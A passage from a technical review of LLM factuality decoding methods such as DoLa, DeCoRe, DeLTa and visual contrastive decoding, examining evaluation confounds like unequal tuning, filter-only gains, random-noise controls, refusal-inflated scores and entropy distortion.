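| Contrast | 52% | 5 | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Second signal | 50% | 5 | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Both | 52% | 25 | 54.0% | 54.0% |

With unequal tuning, the hybrid appears to beat contrast by 0.8 points, although the second signal is useless. The advantage disappears when every decoder has 25 settings. Plain decoding can have settings too, such as a temperature and a repetition penalty. The example assumes that chance affects each setting independently, but real settings often produce the same answers, so the inflation is usually smaller. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and scoring them on another removes the inflation.

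The interaction also takes more data to measure than a simple difference. It combines four noisy scores instead of two, so if their errors are independent, the researcher needs about twice as many questions for the same precision. The paired bootstrap used for detectors also works here if each resample includes the same questions for all four decoders.

### Which decoders have had this test?

| Decoder | What the researchers compared | What is missing |
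|---|---|---|
| DeCoRe | Plain decoding, fixed contrast, entropy-scaled contrast | The same weights in shuffled order |
| ActLCD | Plain decoding, constant layer contrast, learned gate | A gate that opens equally often at random |
| CAI | Plain decoding, gated attention, gated attention with contrast | The same attention change without the gate |
| Das and colleagues' decoder | Two ways of choosing a layer, each with and without extrapolation | Extrapolation without layer contrast |
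| CoCoA | Plain decoding, span search, span search with a disagreement penalty | A penalty of the same size unrelated to disagreement |
| LayerCake | Plain decoding, each contrast alone, the average of both | Each contrast at full strength in the combination |
| Activation Decoding with DoLa | Plain decoding, each method alone, both | Equal tuning of all four |

Only the last two rows have all four cells, and neither shows much benefit from combining. Adding DoLa to Activation Decoding rarely helped. In LayerCake, the punctuation contrast alone raised MC3 on TruthfulQA by 4.3 points and the content-word contrast by 4.7, but the two together raised it by only 5.5, an interaction of −3.5 points. This doesn't prove that the contrasts overlap, because Wu and colleagues average them, so each has only half its usual weight in the combination.

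Das and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On one model, the combined effect of choosing the layer by entropy and extrapolating differs from the sum of their separate effects by 1.3 points on MC1, or about 11 of the 817 questions.

CAI shows how an incomplete comparison can mislead. Lei and colleagues credit the main gains to their attention step rather than to the contrast, but this is true only for captions, not for yes-or-no questions.

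Hybrid decoders most often build on token entropy and layer contrast, but no published decoder appears to have been tested under all four conditions (neither signal, entropy alone, contrast alone, and both together).

### Gains from the filter alone

The plausibility filter can raise accuracy on its own if the baseline samples its words. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether a picture contained a cell phone. It gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2%, so sampling would wrongly produce "Yes" the other 8.8% of the time. A filter with a strength of 0.1 removes "Yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers correctly. Greedy decoding already chooses "No", so the filter can't improve on it.

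He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, tested how much of their own decoder's gain came from the filter. (They are not the He and colleagues who studied masked diffusion models.) DeLTa fits a straight line to each token's logits over the last few layers. It then reads the token's score from the line, either at the final layer or half a layer beyond it, and applies the usual filter. These are accuracies in per cent, with the better of two DoLa versions in each row:

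| | Plain sampling | Filter only | DoLa | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
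| StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| StrategyQA, Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 72.1 |

On the two sets of factual questions, DeLTa never beat the filter, and DoLa was always worse. Adding layer contrast to the filter lowered accuracy, so comparing DoLa only with plain decoding would wrongly credit contrast with gains of 1 to 3 points.

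DeLTa and the filter have identical scores in four of those six rows because tuning set DeLTa to fit its line to the last two layers and read it at the final one. A line fitted to two points passes through both, so DeLTa returned the original final-layer logits and only filtered them. The same thing happened with Qwen on GSM8K. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the TriviaQA results that DeLTa extracts factual knowledge beyond what filtering provides.

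The StrategyQA results are better evidence for using the layers, since DeLTa beat the filter by 2.8 to 6.1 points. DeLTa also beat the filter by more than 2 points on GSM8K with Mistral and Llama. However, the researchers tuned DeLTa over 12 settings for each model and dataset, while the filter and DoLa had fixed settings.

The gain in the filter's own column may not come entirely from the filter either. He et al. applied a repetition penalty of 1.2 to every method except plain sampling, so the filter's gain over plain sampling includes any effect of the penalty.

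This explanation doesn't apply to DeCoRe, ActLCD, END or CoCoA, because they were compared with greedy decoding. It also can't explain differences between DoLa and the rules in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, because both use the same filter.

### Random noise in place of the contrast

Another control replaces the correction with noise of the same size. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this on models that take both images and text. They studied three methods that compare a model's normal prediction with one from a weakened run. To weaken the run, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the picture, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD)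 adds a misleading instruction.

The researchers had three models describe 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the photograph.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

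Greedy decoding did best on every model. On LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues then replaced each correction with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. Replacing VCD this way lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%, and replacing SID lowered it from 51.8% to 51.5%.

The noise probably did not help. Sampling is already random, so small random changes to the scores should make little difference. The filter was still active, and the noise results are close to the 53.4% for the filter alone. The control therefore suggests that VCD's correction made LLaVA's captions worse than they would have been with filtered sampling alone, while SID's correction changed little.

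Bendre and colleagues also counted how often each correction raised or lowered the scores of object words in the captions. In all nine combinations of model and method, the correction raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them (51% to 88% of cases). They take this as evidence that the corrections contain no information about hallucination.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because probabilities depend only on the differences between candidates' logits. A correction can raise an invented object's logit and still make the object less likely, if it raises other words' logits more. A useful correction should raise real objects more than invented ones. On all three models, SID did this on average and VCD did the opposite, but SID beat the filter alone only on LLaVA. The averages also pool words from different points in the captions, so they don't show how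 the corrections affected a real and an invented object that were candidates for the same position.

In tests with yes-or-no questions about objects, a probe of LLaVA's hidden states from the eighth layer on could detect whether the object was in the picture. But when LLaVA answered "Yes", the size of VCD's correction hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.52), and the correction pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". The run with the noisy picture still contained much of the information about which objects were present. Subtracting one run from the other cancels what they share, so a contrast can lose a signal that both runs contain.

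A general push towards "Yes" can still raise accuracy. Bendre and colleagues added one constant to the "Yes" score on every question and reached 86.9% accuracy, beating greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods. Yin and colleagues had found a similar effect on a set where half the correct answers were "Yes" but LLaVA gave that answer only 39% of the time. VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, while a rule that answered "Yes" whenever "Yes" and "No" were close raised it to 89.6%. On another set, where LLaVA already said "Yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

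### How far the image results apply to text

The filter's effect depends only on sampling, so it also applies to text, where DeLTa's results suggest it can be large. The push towards "Yes" has no exact counterpart in written answers, but it resembles the flaw that Da Silva and colleagues found in DoLa's multiple-choice scores, where favouring longer answers also raised scores for reasons unrelated to the facts.

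The noise result is harder to transfer. Contrasts in text models compare layers or mask attention heads instead of damaging a picture, and they may preserve information that VCD loses. The nearest equivalent in a text model comes from Gema and colleagues, who ran DeCoRe with random attention heads masked in place of retrieval heads. These are results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the best number of masked heads in each case:

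| | Greedy | DeCoRe, random heads | DeCoRe, retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, factual consistency score | 47.6 | 60.2 | 66.1 |
| NQ-Swap, exact match | 60.6 | 62.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 56.6 | 55.4 | 56.4 |

Choosing the right heads worked better than choosing random ones on the two tasks that supply a text. But random heads still gave about two thirds of the gain on summaries and 30% of the gain on NQ-Swap. These shares are rough, because the results for random heads varied widely between draws. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, neither version beat greedy decoding.

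Other random controls in text models give mixed results. With random heads, NDAD scored only slightly lower on TruthfulQA, while the random layers that Chuang and colleagues tried in DoLa mostly lowered FACTOR scores. The image studies are therefore a good reason to test every text decoder against a random control, but they don't show that text decoders would fail that test.

### Fewer refusals without better facts

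A decoder can also raise the share of responses that are true and informative by refusing less often. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 36 of them correctly, and refuses the other 40. With a new decoder, it answers 80 questions, 48 of them correctly. The share of true and informative responses rises from 36% to 48%, although the model is right on 60% of the questions it answers in both cases. It also gives 8 more wrong answers, so the gain isn't evidence that the decoder recovers facts more reliably.

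DeCoRe's written TruthfulQA answers show how large this effect can be. Gema and colleagues report separate scores for the questions that the model did not refuse, which makes it possible to split up the overall score. The last two rows are calculated from their figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| | Greedy | Fixed contrast | Entropy-scaled contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 43.9 | 41.7 | 38.7 |
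| True, among questions answered | 65.5 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| True and informative, among questions answered | 60.0 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| True and informative, all questions | 44.6 | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| – part from questions answered | 33.7 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| – part from refusals | 10.9 | 12.4 | 15.3 |

Entropy-scaled DeCoRe scored 8.4 points higher than greedy decoding overall. More than half of that, 4.4 points, came from refusals that the judge apparently counted as both true and informative. Another 3.2 points came from answering more questions, which leaves about 0.9 points for better answers. Scaling by entropy beat the fixed contrast by 4.3 points overall, but a slightly smaller share of its answers were true.

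The same scoring problem lowered DeCoRe's score on the 70-billion-parameter model. With the entropy-scaled contrast, the combined score fell from 66.5% to 49.1%, while the share of true answers among the questions answered fell by only about one percentage point. Most of the drop came from the judge counting fewer refusals as informative.

Gema and colleagues warn against comparing decoders on the questions each one answered, because those sets differ. A fairer comparison would use only the questions both decoders answered, and also report how many questions each decoder got right, got wrong and refused over the whole benchmark. END should be evaluated the same way, since its refusals also fell sharply.

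### How contrast changes the entropy signal

Entropy complicates even a complete four-cell test, because contrast changes the distribution from which entropy is computed. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the final layer gave Paris a probability of 0.70 and Lyon 0.10, but DoLa chose Lyon. Over these two words alone, the entropy was 0.54 bits before contrast. After contrast, Lyon had a probability of 0.94 and the entropy was 0.31 bits, so the model appeared more certain even though its answer had changed from right to wrong.

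Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured this effect in real models. They compared nine decoding methods on question answering, summaries, translation and computer code. For each method, they ranked the outputs by average token entropy and checked how well the ranking separated good outputs from bad ones. On their scale, 100 matches a perfect ranking. The table compares greedy decoding with DoLa:

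| Greedy → DoLa | Average entropy, TriviaQA | Ranking score, TriviaQA | Ranking score, average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.13 → 0.05 | 49.1 → 49.2 | 17.9 → 14.3 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 0.80 → 0.41 | 20.3 → 18.4 | 22.4 → 18.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 0.44 → 0.26 | 53.8 → 52.0 | 26.8 → 25.4 |

DoLa cut the average entropy on TriviaQA by 40–60%, but entropy still ranked the answers almost as well as before. For factual questions, the main danger is therefore that a gate with a fixed threshold, tuned under greedy decoding, would open too rarely if it used the entropy after the layer contrast. On other tasks, the ranking sometimes got worse. For Llama 2's translations, for example, one ranking score fell from 25.0 to 17.4.

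Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that factuality decoding distorts the model's distribution and makes it overconfident. Some of the drop in entropy may come from DoLa's filter, since removing unlikely words tends to lower entropy even without a contrast between layers. Their results for SLED are harder to interpret because its average negative log-likelihood on TriviaQA was −1,721. Negative log-likelihood can't be below zero for word probabilities, so the scores they used were apparently not proper probabilities.

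Low entropy after a correction is also poor evidence that the correction worked. Gema and colleagues report that DeCoRe lowered entropy on three tasks with long answers. They argue that this makes hallucinations less likely, because correct answers tend to have lower entropy than wrong ones. But a decoder can lower the entropy of both correct and wrong answers. On one of the three tasks, multi-step questions without a supporting passage, DeCoRe's accuracy fell from 14.6% to 13.9%.

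A hybrid can avoid part of the problem by measuring entropy before it applies the contrast, as DeCoRe does. The contrast still affects later steps because it has changed the text from which the model predicts the next word. To compare the signals themselves, a researcher can compute both on the same fixed text. The four-cell test then shows what happens when the decoder uses them.

### The range of models tested

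Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DeLTa, *Decoding Uncertainty* and Bendre and colleagues' study used no model larger than 8 billion. Hashimoto and colleagues note that users can't freely change how proprietary models such as GPT-4 decode, so outside researchers have to work with open models.

The few tests on larger models are not encouraging. DeCoRe's average gain shrank from 2.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.2 on the 70-billion-parameter version. Da Silva and colleagues found no consistent benefit from DoLa on three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters. Activation Decoding did help the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it relies on a different signal.

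Training can matter as much as model size. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. When they sampled ten more answers to questions that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong, the model repeated the same invented answer in 68% of cases. If two signals work well together in a base model, one of them may therefore stop being useful after tuning.

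Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have had even less testing. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, applied a contrast to three of them with 30 to 32 billion parameters, to shorten their reasoning rather than to correct facts. A much smaller model reads the text so far under two instructions, one to be brief and one to check everything. The decoder then adds the difference between its two predictions to the large model's logits:

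$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{brief}} - z_{\text{verbose}})$$

On 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, this shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning by 31%, while accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%. Luo and Chen chose $\alpha$ on a separate mathematics contest and used the same value for every model and benchmark, so tuning is unlikely to explain the shorter reasoning. They also ran a control with random targets and report that the effect depends on which tokens the small model pushes down. A contrast can therefore have a specific effect in a large reasoning model, but the experiment did not measure hallucinations.

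No published study appears to test token entropy and layer contrast together as a factuality decoder in a reasoning model. The results could differ from those in ordinary models, because a reasoning model can correct a wrong word later in its chain of thought. Some of the errors that a decoder repairs would then not have reached the final answer even without the decoder.
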